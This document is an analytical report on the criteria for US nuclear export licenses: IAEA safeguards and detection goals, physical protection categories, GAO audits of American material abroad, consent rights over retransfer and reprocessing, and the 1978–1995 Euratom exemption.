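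Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, thinks the figure is much too high. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) repeated the council's proposal to cut it by a factor of about eight. The council estimates that a country with little technical skill needs about 3 kilograms of plutonium for a one-kiloton explosion and 6 kilograms for a twenty-kiloton explosion, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb. It estimates that a highly skilled country needs 1 and 3 kilograms for the same yields. The IAEA still used 8 kilograms in its 2022 glossary.

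The table also lists conversion times and detection goals. Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the weapon. The detection goal is the longest time a sudden diversion should go unnoticed. The table uses the goals Cochran reported in 2005 for countries where the IAEA had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities.

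| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in pure compounds or fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

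Cochran added that the IAEA inspected less often than these goals implied, because it was short of money and member governments resisted more visits.

### The plutonium from one large reactor

A power reactor with an output of one gigawatt needs about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, according to The Science Council's *the LWR versus IFR fuel cycle*, an article that favors a rival reactor design. It discharges about the same weight of spent fuel. Up to 1 percent of that is plutonium, by the figure in the World Nuclear Association's *Processing of Used Nuclear Fuel*. The yearly total is therefore:

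20,000 kg × 0.01 = 200 kg of plutonium

200 kg ÷ 8 kg = 25 significant quantities

Energy Encyclopedia gives a slightly lower figure of 8.9 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, which is 178 kilograms a year, or 22 significant quantities. Over sixty years, the reactor would produce 10 to 12 tonnes of plutonium.

If either the reactor or its fuel came from the United States, criterion 1 covers all of this plutonium and criterion 2 bars its use in explosives. The plutonium is also fairly easy to monitor while it stays in the spent fuel. An American laboratory study that Cochran cites implies about 5 kilograms of plutonium per assembly, so a significant quantity takes two of the forty or so assemblies the reactor discharges each year. The assemblies are large and intensely radioactive, and inspectors can count them.

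This changes if the country has the fuel reprocessed, for which criterion 5 requires American consent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (2015) describes the standard method. Workers chop up the fuel rods, dissolve the contents in hot nitric acid and use a solvent to extract the plutonium and uranium. A fuel factory can then blend the plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel, which supplied about a tenth of the fuel in French power reactors in 2015.

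Separating the 200 kilograms of plutonium does not change their legal status, because it does not change how they were made, but it brings them much closer to a weapon. Conversion time drops from months to weeks, and inspectors inside the plant have to measure liquids and powders instead of counting assemblies. Cochran estimated that a reprocessing plant's records are typically off by 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through. That is at most 2 kilograms for one reactor's 200 kilograms, but 40 to 80 kilograms, or five to ten significant quantities, for a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Cochran concluded that a government with a plant that size could take enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without the IAEA noticing, unless someone informed on it. This is a worst case, since a thief inside the plant would also have to get past cameras and seals, but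 better bookkeeping alone cannot remove the problem.

Criterion 1 becomes harder to apply once the mixed-oxide fuel goes into another reactor, where some of the original plutonium splits and new plutonium forms from the surrounding uranium. If the second reactor came from the United States, that alone means the new plutonium needs safeguards. If the reactor and the uranium both came from elsewhere, the only American connection is the recycled plutonium, which was made from an American export but was never exported itself. It could be argued either way whether criterion 1 covers new plutonium produced from that recycled plutonium. Inspectors would monitor the new plutonium anyway in a country with safeguards on all its nuclear material, but under item-specific safeguards the answer could determine whether they see it at all.

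### Any nuclear explosive device

Criterion 2 forbids using exports for "any nuclear explosive device", whatever the purpose, so India's argument that an explosion could be peaceful would not justify an exception.

The criterion also forbids "research on or development of" such a device, so a government can violate it long before it has a bomb. It would do so if its scientists took a few grams of plutonium from an American reactor to study how to cast a bomb core, or if they used the reactor to collect data for a weapon design, even without removing any fuel.

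Inspectors would struggle to detect either, because they aim to detect diversions of 8 kilograms, and an experiment inside a reactor may leave no discrepancy in the material accounts. South Korea's small undeclared experiments became known when its government disclosed them. For this part of criterion 2, the NRC must rely mostly on the buyer's assurance and on intelligence.

Much weapons research also needs no American exports. Engineers can test the shape and timing of an implosion with a substitute metal, and the IAEA's conversion times assume that they have already done so. If none of the work involved American material, facilities or sensitive technology, it would not violate criterion 2 as written. But it would give the NRC strong reason to doubt the importing government's other assurances, and the executive branch could judge the export harmful to the common defense and security.

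Criterion 2 is harder to apply to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of a nuclear weapon. A reactor can make tritium by irradiating lithium. Tritium is not special nuclear material, so the criterion's wording on material produced with an export does not cover it, and IAEA accounting does not track it. But criterion 2 also bars the use of exported facilities for nuclear explosive devices, and a government that made tritium for warheads in an American reactor would be using the reactor for that purpose.

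Criterion 1 covers material "used in" an American reactor as well as material produced there, but criterion 2 mentions only material produced there. If another country supplied highly enriched uranium for an American research reactor, the leftover uranium could still be suitable for a bomb, but criterion 2 would not cover it because the reactor had not produced it. The safeguards that criterion 1 requires would be the main protection.

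### Submarines and other military uses

Criterion 2 is narrower than the Section 123 guarantee, which also rules out "any other military purpose". A country that fueled a nuclear-powered submarine with American uranium would violate its Section 123 guarantee but not the ban on explosives in criterion 2, because the submarine's reactor drives a propeller.

A country with safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that its commitments do not prohibit. The IAEA gives naval propulsion as an example. The government must first make clear that it has not promised to keep the material in peaceful use, and that it will not use the material in explosives while it is exempt from inspection. A partner that had given the Section 123 guarantee could not truthfully make the first statement about American uranium, so it could not meet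 the conditions for withdrawing it.

Section 127 governs exports "for peaceful nuclear uses", so it would not cover an export meant for a submarine from the start. The United States can supply military reactors under separate defense agreements, which Section 123 exempts from its ban on military use.

The narrower wording of criterion 2 makes sense given the agreements that existed in 1978, most of which banned military uses but did not expressly ban "peaceful" explosives. It is also easier to apply, because "nuclear explosive device" raises far fewer questions of definition than "military purpose", which Section 123 does not define. For example, a power station that feeds a national grid also supplies the country's army bases. Few people would call that a military use of the reactor, but a ban on military uses requires some way to decide which uses count.

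Congress also let the President exempt a proposed agreement from the Section 123 guarantee, though both houses must then pass a joint resolution approving the agreement. Criterion 2 would still apply to each license under that agreement, so the ban on explosive use would remain even if the exemption removed the ban on other military uses.

Neither rule stops a country from using its own uranium in submarines while American fuel runs its power stations. If the country has little uranium, American supply makes the submarine program easier. The same is true of a weapons program in a country with only item-specific safeguards, which is a large part of the case for the additional criterion in Section 128.

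### Plants built with American know-how

Inspectors cannot measure technical knowledge the way they count fuel. The older agreements did not cover plants copied from American designs, and criterion 6 extended coverage to the three most dangerous kinds, those for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production.

The U.S. Congress defined sensitive nuclear technology to include information "incorporated in" a facility or an important component, as well as information on paper. Selling a machine can therefore count as exporting know-how. The definition excludes Restricted Data, a category of classified nuclear information with its own rules.

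Suppose an American company sends a country unpublished drawings for a reprocessing plant. The country builds the plant from local steel and uses it to process local uranium from a reactor of its own design, so no American material enters the building. Criterion 2 bars the use of the separated plutonium in explosives because it covers sensitive nuclear technology, which includes the drawings. Criterion 1 does not cover such technology, so without criterion 6 nobody would have to inspect the plant. Criterion 6 applies all five earlier conditions to nuclear material or equipment that the country produces or builds "by or through the use of" the technology. The same conditions would apply to a second plant built from the drawings.

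It is hard to tell which later plants Section 127 covers. An engineer who ran the first plant might design another twenty years later, with a different layout and better chemistry. Section 127 sets no time limit and no test of how similar two plants must be, so the government would have to show that the engineer had used the American information. The buyer must also promise the same treatment in its agreement for cooperation, for which Section 123 requires a longer list of guarantees, including one against military use.

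Anyone who wants to share this technology needs a specific authorization from the U.S. Department of Energy. The eCFR's *Grant of specific authorization* requires that the State Department agree and that the export satisfy Sections 127 and 128. A buyer of enrichment equipment must accept it under conditions that do not allow "unauthorized replication", and may not use it to enrich uranium above 20 percent.

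### The dispute over Japan

Criterion 6 applies only if the Department of Energy classifies information as sensitive nuclear technology. In the 1980s and 1990s, the department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory helped a Japanese state company with reprocessing, including the design of a system for taking apart spent fuel. The agreement for cooperation that the United States and Japan signed in 1987 prohibited transfers of sensitive nuclear technology. The department said no such transfers had occurred. Under internal guidelines from 1986, it took the recipient's expertise into account, and Japan already knew how to separate plutonium.

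Senator John Glenn, one of the main drafters of the 1978 Act, attacked this reasoning in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *America's Sensitive Nuclear Technology* (1995). He said the information met every part of the definition because it was not public and was important to a reprocessing plant. Congress's auditors had reached the same view in 1986 and 1987. They found that the Act based the test on the information's importance to a plant and did not distinguish between countries.

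The department argued that information may not be "important" to a plant in a country that already knows it, and its lawyers concluded in December 1994 that they could consider a country's existing knowledge. But the department had conceded that the same information might count as sensitive if sent to a country with a less advanced program. Glenn asked what would then stop American laboratories from helping any country that had already shown it could reprocess or enrich, including the countries of most concern.

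Glenn and the auditors had the better reading, because the statutory definition refers to the design and operation of a facility, not to its owner. The department's decision that the information was not sensitive also had serious consequences for criterion 6, because it meant that none of the conditions attached to what Japan built with the information. Officials reached this result by interpreting a definition, using guidelines they adopted without public notice, rather than by waiving the criterion or finding that Japan met it. The current regulation lists a country's existing capabilities among the factors the Secretary of Energy weighs in deciding whether to authorize a transfer. They fit better there, because a transfer can then be acceptable because Japan is advanced and still carry the conditions.

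### Detection and prevention

The main objection to relying on safeguards is that they detect misuse but do not prevent it. Whether detection is enough depends on what other governments can do before the recipient country builds a nuclear explosive.

Leonard Weiss, an aide to Glenn, put this into a formula in a paper that Glenn added to the Congressional Record:

warning time = conversion time − detection time

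Warning is timely if the warning time exceeds the reaction time, which is how long the United States needs to organize an effective diplomatic response. By the IAEA's own figures, if inspectors take the full month that the detection goal allows for plutonium metal, and the government needs ten days to make bomb parts, the warning comes twenty days too late. For fresh mixed-oxide fuel, it comes at least nine days too late. Even for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, the longest conversion time only equals the detection goal, which leaves no time to react. Cochran similarly criticized the goals for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. He argued that a month is longer than a government would need to make the parts, and that even detection within days would leave too little time for the IAEA's staff to report to its governing board and the board to report to the UN Security Council.

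These figures assume that the government has every other part of a weapons program ready, but most buyers of power reactors do not. One study that Cochran cites estimated that a crude reprocessing plant would take four to six months to build, and another put the preparation time at about eight months. Foreign intelligence services may notice the work before any fuel goes missing. Weiss's formula allows for this by making detection time negative. If an intelligence service learns of a plan two months before the diversion, and conversion takes three months, the warning time is five months.

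That reply depends on someone finding the hidden plant. NPEC (2004), a paper on light water reactors, the most common type, objected that governments had promoted these reactors for years on the assumption that nobody could conceal a reprocessing or enrichment plant. Centrifuge enrichment has made that assumption much weaker. Cochran quotes an estimate that a plant able to make 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year could fit in about 500 square meters and use less than 100 kilowatts. The plant could be smaller if it started with low-enriched reactor fuel.

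Supporters' second reply is that safeguards deter diversion. The risk of getting caught can be enough to dissuade a government, which could lose its fuel supply, among other things. Under the eCFR's *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports*, American nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state stop if the President finds that it has exploded a nuclear device, ended its IAEA safeguards or seriously violated them. That is a heavy penalty for a country that depends on imported fuel for its electricity. It deters a government less if it has stockpiled fuel or has another supplier, and the President can waive the penalty, subject to review by Congress.

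The case for safeguards is therefore strongest for an ordinary power reactor in a country that cannot reprocess or enrich. Spent fuel is hard to remove unseen there, and the government would need months of further work, which might be detected. The case is weakest for separated plutonium, which a prepared government could turn into bomb parts before inspectors were due back. Congress recognized this difference in the 1978 Act. For certain requests to reprocess American-origin fuel, or to send the resulting plutonium to a non-nuclear-weapon state, it told officials to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion.

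## Physical protection

Criterion 3 of Section 127, as worded in the U.S. Code, requires "adequate physical security measures" for an exported reactor or nuclear material, and for any special nuclear material used in the export or produced through its use. A country that buys American fuel must therefore guard both the fuel and the plutonium in the spent fuel. Criteria 1 and 2 also cover earlier exports under the same agreement for cooperation, but criterion 3 does not. A country could still meet criterion 3 for a new load of power reactor fuel even if one of its laboratories kept American highly enriched uranium from the 1970s under poor security.

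### Theft and sabotage

Governments are responsible for protecting their nuclear material against thieves, terrorists, dishonest employees and other such threats. The usual physical protection measures are vaults, fences, sensors, alarms, rules for handling material, and guards who can respond to an attack. Safeguards are separate measures for checking whether a government is itself diverting its nuclear material.

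IAEA safeguards and physical protection cannot replace each other. If a gang stole plutonium from a storeroom, IAEA inspectors might learn of it only when they next compared the records with the stock. If an attacker wrecked a reactor's cooling system, the material accounts would still balance. Guards, in turn, do not prevent the government that employs them from diverting material.

A safeguards agreement gives IAEA inspectors the right to enter a plant, but no outsider has a general right to test its fences and guards. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, explains that governments treat physical security as a matter of national sovereignty. They also have a practical reason to keep others out, because a detailed account of a site's defenses would help an attacker.

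### How the NRC defines "adequate"

The 1978 Act gave the NRC sixty days to issue regulations on physical security, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Energy and Defense. The required levels had to be "no less strict" than any international guidelines to which the United States subscribes. They also had to be adequate in the NRC's judgment, so the agency may demand more than the guidelines do. Under criterion 3, a buyer's measures count as adequate if they provide protection equivalent to what the regulations require.

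Section 110.44 of the NRC's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* (10 CFR Part 110) requires physical protection "at least comparable" to the recommendations in the IAEA's INFCIRC/225. Because protection need only be comparable, countries can use different methods. For example, one might post armed guards while another relies on sensors and a fast police response.

INFCIRC/225 is not binding on IAEA members, but a country that wants American reactors or fuel has to match it. The NRC's regulation cites Revision 5, published in January 2011, so a newer edition would not apply until the NRC amended the rule. The NRC did not adopt Revision 5 until July 2014. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) reports that an NRC official said buyers should protect earlier shipments to the standard of whichever edition the regulation currently cites.

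### Three categories of material

The recommended level of protection depends on how useful the material would be for making a nuclear weapon. Appendix M of Part 110 reproduces the IAEA's three categories, with the strictest measures recommended for Category I. The weights it lists for enriched uranium include only the uranium-235.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
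| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, unirradiated | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10% but below 20%, unirradiated | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
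| Uranium enriched to less than 10%, unirradiated | None | None | 10 kg or more |
| Spent fuel that began as natural or low-enriched uranium (under 10% fissile) | None | Any amount | None |

For smaller amounts, and for natural uranium, the guidelines call only for "prudent management practice". The table does not cover plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238.

At 5 percent enrichment, the 20 tonnes of fresh fuel that a large power reactor needs each year contain:

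20,000 kg × 0.05 = 1,000 kg of uranium-235

The amount of fuel is a hundred times the minimum for Category III, but the fuel stays in that category regardless of quantity. Thieves would have to enrich it to make a bomb, which few groups outside governments could do.

A few kilograms of highly enriched uranium for research reactors can fall into the higher physical protection categories. The trade newsletter Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported on an application to export nearly 4.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched up to 93.35 percent, for making isotopes. The uranium contained about 4.5 kilograms of uranium-235, which puts it in Category II, about half a kilogram below the Category I threshold. Research reactor fuel of the same weight and enrichment would also be in Category II. Two such shipments stored together would need Category I protection.

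Separated plutonium reaches Category I at 2 kilograms, a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity. One large reactor's yearly spent fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium, which would be 100 times the Category I threshold if separated and shipped together. Before reprocessing, the same plutonium is in Category II.

Radiation accounts for part of that difference, because thieves could not safely handle recently discharged spent fuel. Highly enriched fuel may likewise drop one category after use, but only while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one meter, a dose rate that could kill a person within hours. The radiation fades over the years, and the fuel returns to its original category once it falls below that level. An old research reactor can therefore need stronger security than when it was running, while its budget and staff are shrinking.

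### Assurances and visits

For criterion 3, the buyer's government gives a written assurance that its physical protection is at least comparable to that recommended in INFCIRC/225. The NRC considers this assurance along with what American officials learn from visits, information exchanges and other sources. It makes one determination for the whole country and keeps it under review. However, a country with good laws and well-guarded power stations may still have a badly protected laboratory.

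American teams have visited foreign sites since 1974. The Department of Energy usually leads them, and the State Department, the NRC and the Defense Department take part. A team first discusses the country's security rules with its government, then inspects the site and compares what it finds with the IAEA guidelines. Countries with Category I amounts of American material have priority, and the agencies aim to return to them at least every five years.

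The teams need permission for every visit. GAO read all 27 agreements for cooperation then in force and found that most provided for consultations on physical security, but none gave the United States an explicit right to verify it. Three older agreements did not require adequate security.

Some visits have led to improvements. At one site, a team recommended perimeter fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers. The auditors later saw a 12-foot fence under construction there and an armed guard outside the building that held the American material. At another site, staff described a recent American visit as a "tour" and had received no written recommendations. A team had found numerous problems at a third site, a research reactor, but the supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation.

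### The 2011 audit

The House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked GAO whether U.S. agencies could account for American nuclear material abroad and assess its security. The auditors studied records of visits and exports, interviewed American and foreign officials, and went to sites in four countries.

American teams made 55 visits to foreign nuclear sites from 1994 through 2010. The sites met the IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and failed to meet them on 21. For the other seven, either the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. These figures are not a reliable estimate of the share of all foreign sites that were secure, because the teams chose where to go and gave priority to places with dangerous material or known problems. But nearly all of these governments had promised adequate security, so an assurance by itself is weak evidence that a site is secure.

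The teams took five years or longer to return after 13 of the 21 failures. GAO estimated that 21 countries had held Category I amounts at some time since 1987 without a visit every five years, and that the agencies had met their goal for only two countries. It also identified 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of highly enriched uranium and that no American team had ever visited.

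One reason was that the agencies did not know exactly where the material was. Their database recorded what left the United States but not what happened to it afterwards. In 1992 Congress had asked for an account of exported highly enriched uranium, and the NRC replied in January 1993, after a ninety-day search. The agencies had verified the location of 1,160 kilograms of the estimated 17,500 still abroad, or less than 7 percent. The rest was not necessarily missing. American and foreign estimates agreed in 22 cases and differed in six. In eight others the foreign partner had not answered in time, and the agencies never finished the comparison.

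By 2011 the United States compared its records every year with those of five partners, only one of which gave figures for each facility. Japan's report was 69 pages long, while Euratom's, which covered 27 countries, was one page long. Australia, a large uranium exporter, compared records with all its partners.

### The agencies' reply

The Departments of Energy and State and the NRC rejected most of GAO's recommendations. They objected mainly to seeking a right of access in future agreements. The State Department said that its teams had gained access to every site they had asked to see, so a formal right would add little. GAO answered that the teams had reached many important sites late or not at all.

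The Energy Department and the NRC also warned that partners would demand the same right in return. American agreements are mostly reciprocal, and the United States holds foreign nuclear material at many sites where the amounts and locations can be classified. This was the agencies' best argument, and GAO added a warning about reciprocity to its recommendations. The State Department also feared losing sales, because a buyer could choose a supplier that asked for less.

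The agencies responded to concerns about the missing inventory by saying that IAEA safeguards already kept track of the material. But IAEA inspectors do not record which material is subject to U.S. conditions, and the IAEA keeps each country's figures confidential. The NRC argued more persuasively for concentrating on highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, since the exact amount of plutonium in spent fuel matters less for security.

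Energy Department officials called the record on theft the best measure of success. They said nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two low-enriched fuel rods disappeared. This record is only partly reassuring. Such thefts are rare, so a long period without one is weak evidence that a particular site could withstand an attack, and a small loss might go unnoticed without a full inventory.

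### What changed afterwards

The agencies acted on several of the recommendations they had opposed. The Energy Department adopted a formal method for choosing sites in 2012 and completed a first inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad in June 2013, which totaled more than 13,000 kilograms. Congress had also ordered the NRC to trace the uranium sent to research and test reactors. *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium* (Horn and Emche, 2015) describes how NRC staff reviewed nearly 1,700 export and 1,400 import transactions. The staff found that the United States had exported about 22,600 kilograms for these reactors since 1957 and that about 6,100 kilograms remained in 20 countries at the end of 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US NRC releases report on the use of HEU in research reactors* (2014). The NRC's narrower scope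 probably explains much of the gap between the 6,100 kilograms it found abroad and the Energy Department's total. By June 2017, the Energy Department had only begun to reconcile its plutonium records, and it expected the work to take years.

The 2015 review found better results than the earlier one. Between April 2009 and March 2015, American teams assessed 43 sites. GAO reported that 32 met the guidelines on the first visit and 13 did not. Those figures add up to 45, so some sites were counted twice, but the share that passed is above 70 percent whether the total is 43 or 45. The earlier review counted visits instead of sites, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

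The same review identified 11 sites, four of them in Category I, that no American team had visited for at least 20 years. Together they held almost 3,600 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium. GAO recommended visits and later marked the recommendation as implemented. However, the explanation on its website describes work that ended in September 2014, a year before the review appeared, so it does not show that anyone has since visited those 11 sites. GAO also wrote there that teams had visited Category I sites as far as practicable "given access concerns", which fits poorly with the State Department's claim that access was never a problem.

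The law changed little. The State Department told GAO in August 2015 that it had not sought access rights because it did not believe partners would accept them. Congress had not amended the Atomic Energy Act to require such rights by September 2016, when GAO closed the matter. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 provided for notices to Congress but also gave American teams no right of entry.

### The value of the criterion after delivery

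Criterion 3 gives the United States the most influence before a shipment leaves, because the buyer wants the license and officials can ask to see the site first. GAO found two cases after 2000 in which American teams visited sites while applications for highly enriched uranium were pending. More recently, the agencies have done the same for low-enriched fuel. A country that needs regular deliveries has a continuing reason to cooperate.

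That influence fades once a buyer no longer needs American material. When a research reactor switches to low-enriched fuel from another supplier, its old highly enriched fuel may stay on site for years with no license application pending. Poor security does not trigger the American right under Section 123 to demand the material back. The President could find that the country had materially violated its agreement, which would stop further American exports, but that would put little pressure on a government that no longer buys them.

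A government has its own reasons to prevent theft and sabotage on its territory, so a promise to guard nuclear material is easier to believe than a promise never to misuse it. When governments fall short, the more likely causes are a lack of money, skill or attention, which American help can address directly. By 2011 the Energy Department had improved security at reactors in 10 countries and removed more than 1,240 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium from abroad.

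The NRC and the Energy Department both pointed out in 2011 that the NRC could also attach security conditions to individual licenses without renegotiating any agreement. Requiring the buyer to let American teams check its security for as long as it holds the material would solve much of the problem. This would be excessive for ordinary power reactor fuel, which is of little use to a thief, but the case for it is strong for highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because the written assurances the NRC now accepts have so often proved wrong when checked.

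## US consent to retransfer and reprocessing

Criterion 4 of Section 127 requires US approval before a buyer retransfers American nuclear exports to another country, and criterion 5 requires it before the buyer reprocesses exported material or alters spent fuel. Both criteria also cover the plutonium that forms in exported fuel.

### What the NRC must find

When the NRC reviews an application, it must find that the buyer's government has accepted, normally in its agreement for cooperation, an American right of prior approval over reprocessing the fuel or sending it abroad. The NRC does not have to decide whether either would be acceptable, and the buyer may not know whether it will want to do either in ten years. The approval comes later, under Section 131 of the Act, when, as Kerr and Nikitin explain, the Secretary of Energy must determine that the arrangement would not be inimical to the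 common defense and security. For reprocessing, the Secretary must also report to the foreign affairs committees of Congress and normally wait fifteen days of continuous session.

Both criteria depend on whether a country's agreement gives the United States the right to approve or refuse retransfer and reprocessing, regardless of the country's record or how the United States would decide its requests.

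Under Criterion 4, an item is retransferred when it moves to another country's jurisdiction, whether or not its owner changes. If a Japanese utility sends American fuel to a plant in Britain, that is a retransfer even if the utility still owns the fuel. A sale to another Japanese utility is not, although Section 123 also requires partners to guarantee that they will not let exports go to "unauthorized persons" at home. A reactor stays in the same jurisdiction even if it sells electricity across a border. The difference between moving an item abroad and serving customers abroad matters more for AI chips, which foreign customers can use remotely.

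Criterion 5 covers the reprocessing of any exported material, but it covers other alterations only to irradiated fuel. For example, cutting open a spent fuel rod to test it requires approval. Making fresh fuel from separated plutonium does not require approval under this criterion, because the plutonium is no longer part of an irradiated fuel element, but Section 123 requires a consent right over that step.

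Like the criterion on physical security, criteria 4 and 5 apply only to the proposed export. A government could therefore accept US consent rights over its next shipment of fuel while refusing them for everything it had bought before.

### The chain condition

Under the second sentence of criterion 4, as worded in the U.S. Code, the United States may approve a retransfer only if the receiving country "agrees that it shall be subject to the conditions required by this section". Those conditions include criterion 4 itself, so each later recipient must agree to them too.

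If Japan asks to send spent American fuel to Britain for reprocessing, Britain must accept safeguards, the ban on explosive use, physical security and the American consent rights for that fuel and the plutonium in it. If Britain later wants to send the plutonium to Switzerland, it must ask the United States again, and Switzerland must accept the same conditions. Without this rule, a single approved retransfer could free the material from American conditions even if Japan kept its promises, because Britain would not have made any.

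In the retransfer condition, the words "this section" refer to Section 127. Read literally, the condition does not require the new recipient to have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, because that requirement is in Section 128. The United States can still refuse the retransfer or write the requirement into an agreement.

The chain also depends on the holder asking for US consent first. Some holders did not ask, as shown by the retransfer violations that the Comptroller General found before the 1978 Act.

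### An American reactor with foreign fuel

Criteria 1 to 3 cover special nuclear material produced through the use of either exported material or exported facilities, but criteria 4 and 5 mention only that "produced through the use of such material". The difference matters when a reactor and its fuel come from different suppliers.

Suppose that an American company exports a large power reactor and the buyer fuels it entirely with Russian uranium. The reactor produces about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The license criteria require the buyer to keep that plutonium under safeguards, physically protect it and never use it in a nuclear explosive. Under those criteria, the buyer would need American approval to retransfer the reactor, but could have the plutonium reprocessed or send it to a third country without asking the United States.

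If the reactor were Russian and the fuel American, the buyer would need approval for both steps. The table shows how the rules apply to the plutonium in each case. The last column assumes that any American reactor or fuel was exported under an agreement that meets the 1978 requirements.

| Reactor | Fuel | Safeguards, no explosive use, security (criteria 1–3) | US consent under criteria 4 and 5 | US consent under a newer Section 123 agreement |
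|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American | Russian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Russian | American | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian | Russian | No | No | No |

The wording of Criterion 4 suggests that the omission was deliberate, though it could be a drafting slip, since plutonium from an American reactor is equally dangerous whoever supplied the fuel. The first half of the sentence lists materials, facilities and sensitive nuclear technology, but the second half mentions only "such material". An official who treated the two phrases as identical would be rewriting the sentence. Congress may have had a practical reason for the narrower rule, because American companies had built most of the world's reactors, and a wider rule would in time have given the United States a say over a great deal of fuel that other countries had sold.

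Congress took the wider approach in Section 123. Under the U.S. Code, a partner must guarantee that it will get consent before transferring special nuclear material produced in an American facility, and approval before reprocessing any material "used in or produced through the use of" such a facility. Both guarantees cover the plutonium from the Russian fuel. The reprocessing guarantee also covers the Russian uranium, because the buyer used it in the reactor.

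This only partly closes the gap. The guarantees bind only partners whose agreements contain them, and an agreement from before 1978 may not. Even a new agreement may treat old reactors differently. The 1995 agreement between the United States and Euratom (*Euratom 123*) applies to equipment from earlier agreements "only to the extent covered by those agreements". A European utility that bought an American reactor in the 1970s and now runs it on Russian fuel therefore appears to need no American consent to reprocess that fuel.

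The same agreement contains a rule for a reactor from another supplier that burns a mixture of American and other fuel. The American consent rights cover only a share of the plutonium:

covered plutonium = total plutonium × (American material used ÷ all material used)

If 5 of a reactor's 20 tonnes of fuel are American and the fuel produces 200 kilograms of plutonium, the United States has consent rights over a quarter of the plutonium, or 50 kilograms. This share is an accounting convention, because nobody can tell which plutonium atoms came from which fuel.

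### The Euratom exemption, 1978–1995

Euratom was the most important partner that could not meet criterion 5 in 1978. Its 1958 and 1960 agreements with the United States did not require US approval for reprocessing, and two of its members, France and Britain, had large reprocessing industries. Retransfers were less of a problem because the United States already approved exports of its material from Euratom case by case, according to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995).

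Without the exemption in Section 126, the NRC would have had to stop licensing reactor fuel for Euratom as soon as the Act took effect. The exemption let trade continue until March 10, 1980, if Euratom agreed to negotiate. Each export still had to meet the other criteria and the non-inimicality test.

Euratom agreed in July 1978, with a reservation. Carter (1980), in *Exports of Nuclear Fuels*, told Congress that the Europeans would not discuss issues covered by the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation until that multinational study was complete. Those issues included the substance of the dispute, so the first two meetings, in November 1978 and September 1979, could do little more than clarify each side's position. Carter determined that ending cooperation would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation objectives, partly because it would damage the country's reputation as a reliable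 supplier. On February 12, 1980, he signed an order extending the exemption to March 10, 1981.

Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton made the same determination every year. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) suggested that the yearly decision might be "an irritant that serves no useful purpose". It also reported that foreign governments were generally reluctant to renegotiate and that the effort had apparently strained relations with some of them.

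The negotiating record supports the auditors. In a message to Congress, the White House (1995) listed 21 rounds of talks from November 1978 to September 1991, but none between April 1980 and January 1982, and only one in each of the next three years. Formal negotiations did not begin until 1992. As long as the President renewed the exemption, Euratom received its fuel and had little reason to concede the point.

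The main agreement was due to expire on December 31, 1995. The President could suspend criterion 5 by executive order, but major exports also required an agreement for cooperation. Early in 1994 the European Commission asked Secretary of State Warren Christopher for a waiver, presumably the exemption that Section 123 allows for a new agreement. Christopher refused in June but promised to negotiate flexibly.

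The Commission estimated that a lapse of many years could endanger up to 10 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) of European reprocessing and other fuel business, and cost the United States a similar amount in potential sales. Such a lapse would also stop Japan and Switzerland from sending American-origin spent fuel to European plants. But the Commission thought a short lapse would do little damage, since Europe was becoming less dependent on American supply and most of the foreign spent fuel had already arrived.

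Clinton's last extension, signed on March 9, 1995, ran only until the agreements expired. The two sides signed a new agreement on November 7, and Clinton sent it to Congress on November 29. It took effect on April 12, 1996, more than three months after the old one had expired, so the United States briefly let its main legal basis for nuclear trade with Euratom lapse.

The new agreement had an initial term of thirty years and renews automatically for five-year periods after that. Either side can end it at the close of any period with six months' notice. The initial term ended in April 2026, and Kerr and Nikitin's September 2026 edition still lists the agreement with its automatic renewals.

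### Energy planning and sovereignty

Euratom objected first to the change in terms. It had signed binding agreements and built an industry around them before a US law required more. According to *Atomic rumblings*, an article from the early 1980s, Euratom's members thought the United States was reneging, and the yearly waiver did not satisfy them.

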